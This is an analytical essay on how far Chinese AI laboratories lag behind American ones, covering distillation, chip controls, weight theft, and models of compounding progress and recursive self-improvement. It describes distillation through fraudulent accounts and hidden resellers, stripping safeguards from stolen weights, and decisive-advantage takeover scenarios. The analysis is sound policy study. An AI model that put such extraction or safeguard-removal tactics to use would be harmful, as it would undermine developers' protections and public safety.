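The slowest way to catch up is to work things out independently. According to She Zongming's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), Moonshot attributes the jump in Kimi K3 to its own design changes, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) and a way for the model to relate distant parts of a text with less computation. A laboratory that discovers a method understands why it works and can keep improving it without help. But discovery requires experiments, which take computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A laboratory with a much smaller computing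 budget has to choose its experiments carefully and get more out of each chip.

A published paper can spare a follower months of trying ideas that do not work, and an open-weight model lets anyone inspect its design directly. But papers rarely include the training data, the failed attempts or the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together, and the leading American companies disclose little about how they train their best models.

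Hiring fills some of those gaps. An engineer who moves from a leading laboratory to a follower knows which approaches failed and what the successful one looked like in practice. This knowledge is hard to protect because engineers remember it after they leave. But it goes out of date in a fast-moving field, and the engineer arrives without the old employer's chips, data or code.

Distillation trains a follower's model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The follower's model can pick up ways of reasoning, writing code and using software tools without the follower paying experts to write examples. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains that laboratories now use such data mainly as a "cold start", to bring a model to the point where it can attempt hard tasks. The large gains come afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which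 the model tries many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. For that stage the follower needs its own problems and a great deal of its own computing power.

Distillation also does not give a follower the feedback that the leader gets from its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on this feedback. A follower can copy the improved model's answers, but it cannot repeat that training without the users.

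Stealing a model's weights is the only way for a follower to gain a whole capability at once. A thief with enough chips could run the model within days, remove its safeguards, and query it without limit to train other models. The weights do not include the training data or the recipe for the next model, so the thief would immediately start to fall behind again, though from a much better position. Published lags are weak evidence about theft, because a government that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to use it quietly and keep it out of benchmarks.

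A follower learns nothing about AI by smuggling or renting chips, but it needs chips to use the other routes. Anthropic lists several recent cases. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was possible because US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

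A follower that rents computing power can lose it if the owner or a foreign government cuts off access. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States would keep far more computing power. The three-month lag that Epoch found in October 2025 suggests that the prediction about models was nearly right. A follower's best model can therefore be almost as good as the leader's even if its models can do far less work in total.

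### How much does distillation explain?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting about 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it also accused Alibaba, saying its affiliates had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total at 44.8 million or more exchanges and about 49,000 accounts.

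MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, whose R1 model first alarmed Washington, for only 150,000. Moonshot went on to build the best Chinese model, though it had only about a quarter of MiniMax's volume. The counts cover different periods and include only what Anthropic detected on its own service, but they don't suggest that the company that copied most gained most.

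If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 44.8 million exchanges would yield about 90 billion tokens. Developers use many trillions for a large model's initial training, so distillation on this scale could not replace that stage. But it would be a very large supply for the later stages of training, where examples of good work are scarce and expensive.

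SCSP also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Gathering the answers evidently takes little time, so when a follower lags by several months, most of the delay must come from the training afterward or from capabilities that the answers do not convey.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and SCSP presents the numbers as allegations, but other evidence supports the accusations. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and finds that the use of American models' output is becoming more sophisticated. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study that tested models for signs of distillation and found Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3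 among those with the strongest signs. It also describes a project by researchers at Xidian University, working with a laboratory of China's paramilitary police. The researchers had an OpenAI model write eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and reported that this greatly improved their own model.

This evidence shows that Chinese developers distil American models, but not how much of their progress comes from doing so. SCSP likewise notes that benchmark scores cannot distinguish gains due to distillation from gains due to Chinese engineering.

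She Zongming argues that distillation can help a company follow, but that the design changes in Kimi K3 took engineering that Moonshot could not have copied from another model's answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro then improved on K3 after American companies had tightened their defences, which he regards as a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models come entirely from distillation. The improvement does refute that extreme claim, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate one, because Moonshot could have kept using answers it had collected earlier and no block stops every account.

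Z.ai, however, may have been slowed by limits on distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the company's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed a planned November release partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model, but such a delay is what one would expect if distillation mattered.

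Amazon can draw on far more chips than Moonshot, yet its Ergo model was three months further behind in Raschka's ranking, which suggests that computing power does not explain everything. Moonshot may have gained from copying other models' answers while Amazon did not copy them, or its engineers may have been better. On the evidence as a whole, distillation most likely makes following cheaper and somewhat faster for laboratories that are already good, but does little for others.

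### The lag depends on what the leader does

Any lag is measured while the follower is drawing on the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and an American-derived part. The home-grown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, reinforcement learning environments that Chinese companies buy from American suppliers, and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work.

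Two followers can be equally far behind the leader on benchmarks but depend on it to different degrees. Suppose each is four months behind, and one makes all its progress on its own while the other owes half its progress to the leader. If the leader cut off all access, the first would stay four months behind. The second would advance only half a month for every month of the leader's progress, so after a year it would be ten months behind.

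The same division determines whether a follower would overtake a leader that slowed down, the case that most concerns tilmanr and Schaeffer. *America First* notes a tension in the American debate, where people who say that China copies its progress from the United States also warn that China would race ahead if the United States paused.

The two parts are hard to separate in practice. A Chinese engineer who writes training code with Claude's help is doing home-grown work, but doing it faster because of an American model. The home-grown part would also change after a cut-off. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* points out that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples as good as those Western companies buy, and that labs distil because it is cheaper and easier. The second follower in the example would probably start paying such experts and end the year less than ten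 months behind.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories owe enough of their progress to American technology that Washington should act. It considers computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and the United States and its allies have far more of it than China. Chinese laboratories have talented staff, but Anthropic argues that they remain close only because they evade the chip controls and distil American models. If governments stop both practices, it expects the gap in computing power to produce a gap in capability.

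The paper estimates the American lead in May 2026 as "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. Chan gave a similar estimate in April, telling a congressional committee that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. The paper's other figure, 12 to 24 months, is a goal that Anthropic says the United States and its allies may be able to reach if they act now. In its favourable scenario, China does not match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are still only a few months behind.

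There is good evidence that the United States has much more AI computing power than China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Anthropic cites an estimate that it would be eleven to one if controls tighten. Anthropic also cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

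The further claim of a 12-to-24-month lead is much less well supported. Anthropic does not calculate how many months of lead a given ratio of computing power produces, and with a ratio of seven or nine to one, the measured lag has been about four months. Anthropic argues that leaks have hidden the true effect. That may be true, but it means any lag would fit the argument, since a short one counts as proof of leaks and a long one would count as proof that controls work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the measures it recommends, which would weaken its cheapest competitors.

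### Do chip controls work?

The controls have clearly hampered Chinese developers. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the chip shortage as a main constraint, according to Anthropic, and they have less reason than American companies to exaggerate the effect of American policy. It is less clear whether the controls have lengthened the lag. Chinese models stayed within about four months of the frontier on Epoch's index while the controls were in force, and the gap in security skills shrank, but without the controls the lag might have been shorter still, or China might already be ahead.

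A better test began on 19 November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule took effect that uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to close the gap in the law on remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. The rule could also push GLM-5.5 into 2027.

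A longer interval between releases increases the average lag. If Moonshot is two months behind on the day of each release and releases a model every six months, its lag climbs from two months to eight before the next model arrives, and averages five. With twelve months between releases, it climbs from two to fourteen and averages eight. Other Chinese companies would release models in the meantime, so the national lag would rise by less. Still, less frequent releases would be enough to produce a lag like the nine months Ahmed forecasts, even if Chinese research got no worse.

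Chinese developers are already adapting. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (weights). Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times as large. Anthropic replies that efficiency multiplies computing power without replacing it, and that finding more efficient methods itself takes many experiments. Both claims can be true, because an improvement in efficiency helps a laboratory with few chips and also helps one with ten times as many, provided the larger one learns of it.

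Chip controls take customers away from American chipmakers and from data centres in other countries. Some of those data centres are now looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to the same newspaper. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Anthropic finds little evidence that this effort will threaten American leadership and notes that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. If Anthropic is wrong, the United States will have a longer lead for a few years and then lose its hold over the chip supply.

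### Blocking distillation, securing weights and keeping secrets

Laboratories can act against distillation themselves by looking for accounts that send large numbers of similar prompts, checking who their customers are, and withholding the detailed reasoning behind an answer. But a company copying a model can look much like any other heavy user. SCSP describes "transfer stations", resellers that pass on requests from many customers and hide where the requests came from. A laboratory that blocks a reseller stops the distillers among its customers, but also the people who only wanted to use the model. Anthropic wants Congress to make distillation campaigns clearly illegal and to help laboratories share information about them. It adds that chip controls would also help, because a follower needs computing power to use the answers it collects.

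Securing weights deserves priority for a different reason. Theft could reduce L to days, whereas every other route leaves the leader with months of advantage. Strong protection requires giving fewer people access, checking staff more closely and isolating computers, all of which slow the laboratory's research and so raise K. The value of this protection is hard to demonstrate, since a successful defence looks the same as no attempted theft. It also has to be combined with other measures, because a laboratory that guards its weights perfectly but sells unlimited access to the model still leaves followers a slower route.

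A laboratory can extend its lead further by delaying distillers' access to a new model, which adds the whole delay to the time they need to catch up. If copying takes three months after release and the laboratory waits three months before releasing, the follower is six months behind. During the delay, the laboratory can use the model for its own research and share it selectively, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

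A company that keeps a model secret loses sales, which few companies can bear for long while they are paying for huge data centres. Secrecy also stops outside researchers from looking for faults in the model. A government that relies on public releases to judge the frontier will underestimate both its own country's position and the dangers that are a few months away.

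## Does compounding progress make a lead grow?

A lead of a few months can be small or large, depending on how much the leader achieves in that time. Suppose capability doubles every six months on some agreed measure, and the follower is always six months behind. The leader is then twice as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every three months instead, the six-month lag covers two doublings, and the leader is four times as capable. If the follower also learns to copy twice as fast, its lag drops to three months and the leader is again twice as capable.

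A constant lag gives a constant ratio when growth is steady, but a rising ratio when growth accelerates. Suppose the frontier doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth.

| Year | Doublings in the year | Capability ratio at a six-month lag | Lag that would hold the ratio at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 6 months |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 months |
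| 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 months |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 months |

When progress compounds, a follower that stays the same amount of time behind the leader still falls further behind in capability every year. To keep the capability gap from growing, it would have to copy four times as fast by the fourth year as in the first.

These ratios need a scale that defines "twice as capable". Researchers often use effective compute, the amount of computation a developer using older methods would need to get the same performance. Four times the effective compute doesn't make a model four times as useful or as dangerous. Chatbot users might hardly notice the difference, but it could matter a great deal if it gave the model the ability to break into a certain kind of network.

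### Growth against copying

The table takes the lag as given, but the lag is the outcome of a contest between the leader's growth and the follower's copying. A small model captures it with two yearly rates:

- **e** is how much faster the leader grows through its own efforts than the follower does.
- **d** is the rate at which the follower closes the remaining gap by copying.

If r is the follower's capability as a share of the leader's, then

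change in r = d(1 − r) − er

Copying helps most when the follower is far behind, because there is more to copy. The follower settles at r = d/(d + e), where the two terms balance.

If d and e are both 1, the follower settles at half the leader's level. If the follower copies three times as fast (d = 3), it settles at three-quarters. If d stays at 1 and the leader's edge doubles (e = 2), it settles at a third. Doubling both rates leaves it at half.

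If e and d stay constant, the lead does not grow indefinitely, however large the leader's edge. The ratio keeps growing only if e keeps rising relative to d. Compounding therefore makes a lead grow if AI that helps build AI speeds up the leader's own research more than it speeds up copying.

In the model, a follower's lag can also shrink without any gain in its capability relative to the leader. Suppose the leader grows at a rate of 2, doubling about every four months, while the follower grows at 1 by its own efforts and copies the leader at a rate of 1. The follower settles at half the leader's level, which puts it one doubling, or about four months, behind. If the leader speeds up to 4 and the follower's own growth rises to 3, with copying unchanged, the difference between their growth rates is still 1 and the follower stays at half the leader's level. But a doubling now takes about two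 months, so the lag is also about two months. The fall in the cyber lag that AISI measured between 2025 and 2026 could partly reflect both sides speeding up in this way.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

The argument for a runaway lead depends on recursive self-improvement. Once AI does much of the research, a follower with an older model gets less help at every step, so e rises with each generation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that this could entrench the American lead over China.

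The economist Parker Whitfill doubts that compounding progress makes a lead grow. Suppose a company's sixth model builds its seventh, and the seventh builds the eighth. A follower that gets hold of the eighth can use it to build the ninth, taking the lead without having paid to develop the seventh or eighth.

Besides keeping its best model to itself for a while, a leader can sell only models that are weaker or good at just one kind of task. If AI research takes a great deal of computation, the leader can also limit how much computation each customer uses. These measures all fail if someone steals the weights.

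Whitfill's objection is a strong argument against the idea that compounding automatically protects a leader, but a follower doesn't move ahead just by obtaining the eighth model, because the leader had it earlier and has already started on the ninth. Suppose each company takes four months to build a new generation with the help of the last, and the follower steals every model one month after the leader finishes it. The follower then stays one month behind. To overtake the leader, it would need more chips or better researchers, or the leader would have to spend its computing power on customers instead of research.

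The thief's one-month lag matters more, however, as progress speeds up. If each generation doubles capability and takes four months, a one-month lag leaves the leader about 19% more capable. If generations shorten to one month, the same lag leaves the leader twice as capable. Even a follower that can steal everything therefore has to steal faster to keep the gap from growing.

A follower that is short of chips can buy access to the leader's model, which runs on the leader's chips, and use it for research work that its own chips could not support. But it still has to run its experiments on its own hardware, and the leader can cut off its access.

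### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

This dispute predates today's models. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued against the view that gradual progress would rule out a runaway leader. A soft takeoff is a continuous rise in AI capability spread over many projects, rather than a sudden jump in one. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to.

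Those who expected a soft takeoff to keep power balanced often cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had said the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". They thought innovations spread through trade and theft, so the leader always has rivals that are only slightly weaker and can combine against it. They also thought no single project was likely to out-innovate everyone else put together.

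Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture but drew a different conclusion. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, which is a normal lead for a technology project. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over, even in a soft takeoff.

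He used a toy model to show that the leader doesn't need to out-innovate the rest of the world. Each project makes innovations and either publishes them for everyone to use or keeps them private. The project with the most private innovations is ahead of every other project, even though the others together invent far more. Its lead grows because it adds private innovations slightly faster than the runner-up does.

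The argument depends on two assumptions. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to increase only a little when research sped up, because the same kinds of people and institutions would be keeping the secrets. He also expected investors or governments to support an unprofitable project for years, so it would not have to sell its discoveries. In the notation above, e rises at least tenfold while d hardly changes. Starting from d = e = 1, a tenfold rise in e alone takes the follower from half the leader's level to an eleventh of it. If d also rises tenfold, the follower stays at half.

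The counterargument from trade is that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less, so it has less to spend on research, and others may band together and refuse to share with it in return. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form in AI, where progress depends more on a few talented people talking face to face than on exchange across a whole economy. He also thought a single project would leak far less than a country.

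His assumption about leaks fits some channels better than others. Engineers do not change jobs ten times as often because research has sped up. But distillation does not require a spy, and better AI should help a follower process the answers it collects from the leader's model. The rate of copying probably rises with AI progress, though perhaps not in proportion.

Kokotajlo later concluded that one of the essay's key arguments was flawed. The toy model shows that the hoarder is ahead, but not by how much. Suppose a project makes 5% of the world's innovations and hides all of them for three years, while the world innovates at ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution. In that time the world makes 30 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, and the hoard is 5% of that, or a year and a half. At a hundred times the speed, the hoard is worth 15 years, only half of what he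 thought a takeover required. To get far enough ahead for a takeover, the project would need a much larger share of the world's research, or a hoard that sped up the project's own work.

It is also risky to assume that a lead will stay the same length when AI accelerates progress. Suppose one project is a year ahead of another because the work takes a year. If AI then makes both projects ten times as fast, the follower can do that work in about five weeks. The lead stays at a year only if AI speeds up the leader and not the follower. Kokotajlo did imagine the lead narrowing from a year to six months along the way. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of earlier progress, but six months at 10 to 100 times the earlier speed equals 5 to 50 years.

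### Has compounding begun?

For years this argument lacked measurements, because only the laboratories knew how much AI was contributing to their research. The best public evidence now is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

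The main measure was the score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted about equally well. Most of the team settled on a rate of about two for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

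The result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding the newer internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes a lasting change of pace more likely.

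When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible reasons. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort the comparison. The 1.4 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much other companies have sped up.

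### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A lab can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, which would not be compounding. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

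That 80% is a judgement, and the people closest to the work disagreed. One Anthropic researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI help they now tried far more ideas. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

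Another possible explanation is the switch to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures since 2023. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Switching to a better method speeds up progress even if AI does nothing to speed up research. But developers began making that switch well before October 2025, so it does not easily account for a further doubling afterwards.

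Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is commercially convenient, but if it is sincere, it would mean Anthropic has methods that its rivals have not already picked up from its models' answers, which bears on the value of a lead.

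Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research has shifted. In August it told the public that AI was making the work much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By November Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires overall progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause.

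### Twice the progress takes much more than twice the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She mainly argues that doubling a lab's progress requires AI to make its researchers far more than twice as fast.

Capability grows through better methods and more training compute. If each contributes half of the usual growth and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

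Better methods in turn come from researchers' labour and the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so research speed rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the speed then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. She estimates that AI would have to make each researcher about ten times faster, and calls the number very uncertain.

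Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls in October, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a researcher with a finished experiment may still have to wait for a training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These measures agree only loosely, but all are well above two.

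Cotra's assumption also helps answer Whitfill's objection. Suppose the leader has nine times the follower's computing power, the ratio Parrack gives for the United States and China, and their human researchers are equally good. The leader can run nine times as many experiments with the same labour, so it does research three times as fast. Once AI does the research, chips also supply the labour. The leader then has nine times as much of both inputs and works nine times as fast, even if the follower has stolen the same model, because the follower still has fewer chips to run it on.

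Nine times is an upper bound, because a hundred copies of a researcher get in each other's way and find fewer new ideas per copy than ten would. American chips are also divided among several rival companies, which use many of them to serve customers. Still, automation should make a lead in computing power matter more than it does now, so e could rise even when models leak.

### What faster progress has done to the gap so far

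METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its followers, so its result doesn't show whether e has risen. The measured lags provide a little evidence. The lag on general indexes stayed at three to four months between October 2025 and December 2026, though the index was not the same throughout. Over roughly the same period, frontier progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. A three-month lag at the end of 2026 therefore represents as much progress as a four-to-six-month lag would have a year earlier.

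The lead in capability has probably grown, while the lead in months has stayed about the same. The comparison is rough, because the higher figure describes one company and includes models it has not released. A steady lag behind an accelerating leader implies that the followers have sped up too, whether by copying faster or by using AI in their own research. So far the evidence looks more like the table at the start of this section than like a leader pulling away.

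That could change quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. The measurements may not keep up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models' research abilities are getting harder to measure, and Anthropic's models are close to the top of many benchmarks in its index.

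### RAND's model of permanent advantage

A lead might also compound through the economy, even without AI that improves itself. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two blocs of countries to study when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence becomes permanent. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its lead is self-reinforcing and the follower has no feasible policy to restore the balance in time to matter.

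The model follows three gaps between leader and follower:

- the technology gap, which is how much better the leader's AI is;
- the deployment gap, which is how much more the leader's economy uses AI;
- the hardware gap, which is how much more capacity the leader has for running it.

Some versions also include a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories and machines. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity, and doubling a gap turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one.

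The leader starts with a head start that fades after a time. If there is plenty of hardware, two equations then govern what happens:

change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap

The two λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink on its own. A negative rate means the follower catches up, and at −0.14 a year the gap halves in about five years. β represents learning by doing, in which wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology, and ρ represents the effect of better technology on use. The gaps close if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ.

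In an invented example, both λ terms are −0.14, so their product is about 0.02, and the two gaps start out equal. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps still close, but they take 17 years to halve instead of the five they would take without feedback. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, and the gaps grow, doubling in just under 12 years. In the second case, each gap would close on its own, but the feedback between them, which Sytsma calls a deployment flywheel, makes the advantage permanent.

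In an intelligence explosion, λₓ itself is positive because better AI directly produces better AI. The technology gap then grows regardless of how widely either side uses the technology. In RAND's model, an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for permanent dominance.

A hardware shortage can help either the follower or the leader. A leader that wants to use more AI than its data centres can run has to wait, which gives the follower time. But if the leader's income from AI pays for new data centres faster than the follower can build them, the shortage keeps the follower out. Slow investment in ordinary capital mainly delays the effect on income, and when hardware is plentiful, this delay does not decide whether the leader pulls away. For example, suppose the leader's AI is twice as good, the leader uses AI twice as intensively, and capital earns a third of output. The leader's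 income per person is at first about 2.5 times the follower's, and rises to four times once investment has caught up.

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma simulated thousands of trajectories with values from very wide ranges. Sytsma classed a trajectory as most severe if the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. The trajectories fell into two groups, one in which the spread of technology and slow investment wore the lead away, and another in which the feedback was strong enough to turn even a modest lead into extreme dominance.

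Followers achieved much more by acting while the gap was small than by making a stronger effort later. They could delay or avoid dominance that came from deployment and reinvestment, but they had little influence over an intelligence explosion once it was under way. A follower therefore needs to know both how far it is falling behind and why, and to have its response ready before it is sure of either.

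The simulations are not forecasts. Sytsma assumes that AI works reliably and can perfectly replace human labour, and leaves out misuse and loss of control. The simulations also keep the strength of catch-up constant however wide the gap becomes. If catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, as copying does in the simpler model above, the leader would end up with a very large but finite lead.

Easy copying makes it harder for compounding progress to widen a lead. A λₓ of −0.14 means that half the technology gap closes in five years. If followers could close half of it in three months, λₓ would be about −2.8, and β times ρ would have to be 20 times as large for the lead to grow. If followers copied that fast, the leader would need some other advantage, most likely in hardware.

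Adoption also matters more here than in models of a pure technology race. If the follower uses AI more widely than the leader, the deployment gap is negative and the follower learns more from use. If China left the frontier to the United States and concentrated on using AI, it would then close the technology gap faster than it could by copying alone.

### Closed and connected laboratories

RAND's model treats each bloc as a unit, while *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) examines the research process itself and the exchange between laboratories. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. An improvement in AI makes later research more productive but uses up some of the easier discoveries. If the gain in productivity outweighs the growing difficulty, each improvement leads to a larger one.

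The reproduction number is χa/σ, where a is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and the rest of development, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, half of the gain survives at the start, and σ is 2, so the number is 0.75 and improvements fade. Later, 88% of the gain survives, so the number rises to 1.06 even though σ has risen to 2.5, and improvements build on one another. The number then falls below one again as discoveries become scarcer.

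The same number determines whether the gap in progress between two isolated laboratories on the same path grows, if we ignore the delay before a gain returns as faster research. The leader moves faster and pulls further ahead when the number is above one. When it is below one, the follower gains ground because it has easier problems left to solve. With no feedback, a follower at 40% of the way to the limit of current methods would progress 44% faster than a leader at 50%. In either case, the follower reaches each point the same number of months after the leader.

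Extra money and chips speed up both the gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas, so in the simplest version of the model they don't change the number. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that improvements are compounding, and compounding can start before progress noticeably speeds up. METR's 1.9 is consistent with a number above or below one.

Burtsev places artificial general intelligence halfway to the limit and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. With no feedback, getting from one to the other takes 72 years, and a six-month lag is negligible. With the strongest feedback he tries, the same transition takes about five and a half months, so a follower six months behind would reach general intelligence only after the leader had reached superintelligence. These settings are illustrative, and he has no direct measurements of a, χ or σ to narrow them down.

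When laboratories learn from each other, each one's progress depends on the whole network. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. If the laboratories worked separately, their gains would fade, because 0.7 is below one. When they learn from each other, each improvement leads to a total of 1.1 more, which is their reproduction number, so their gains compound. Burtsev compares three such networks, each with three members.

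| Network | Research effort | Delay before gains return | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

The open network reaches superintelligence first despite putting in the least effort, because its members keep building on one another's discoveries. Competing blocs put in 50% more effort and reach general intelligence first, but weaker exchange slows them after that. Among the closed laboratories, the leader starts with a number of exactly one and the others start below it, so the gap between them gradually widens.

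A leader therefore gets some benefit from leaks, because some of what followers learn comes back as papers, methods and open models that the leader can use. Preventing leaks would protect its share of the frontier but could delay progress at the frontier, by almost four years between the closed and open cases here. A government that mainly fears a rival's short lead might accept that delay, and one that also fears superintelligence arriving too soon might welcome it.

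## What can a rival do while a state is behind?

The main argument for racing is that being second is dangerous. How dangerous it is depends on what a rival can do with its lead before the other side catches up.

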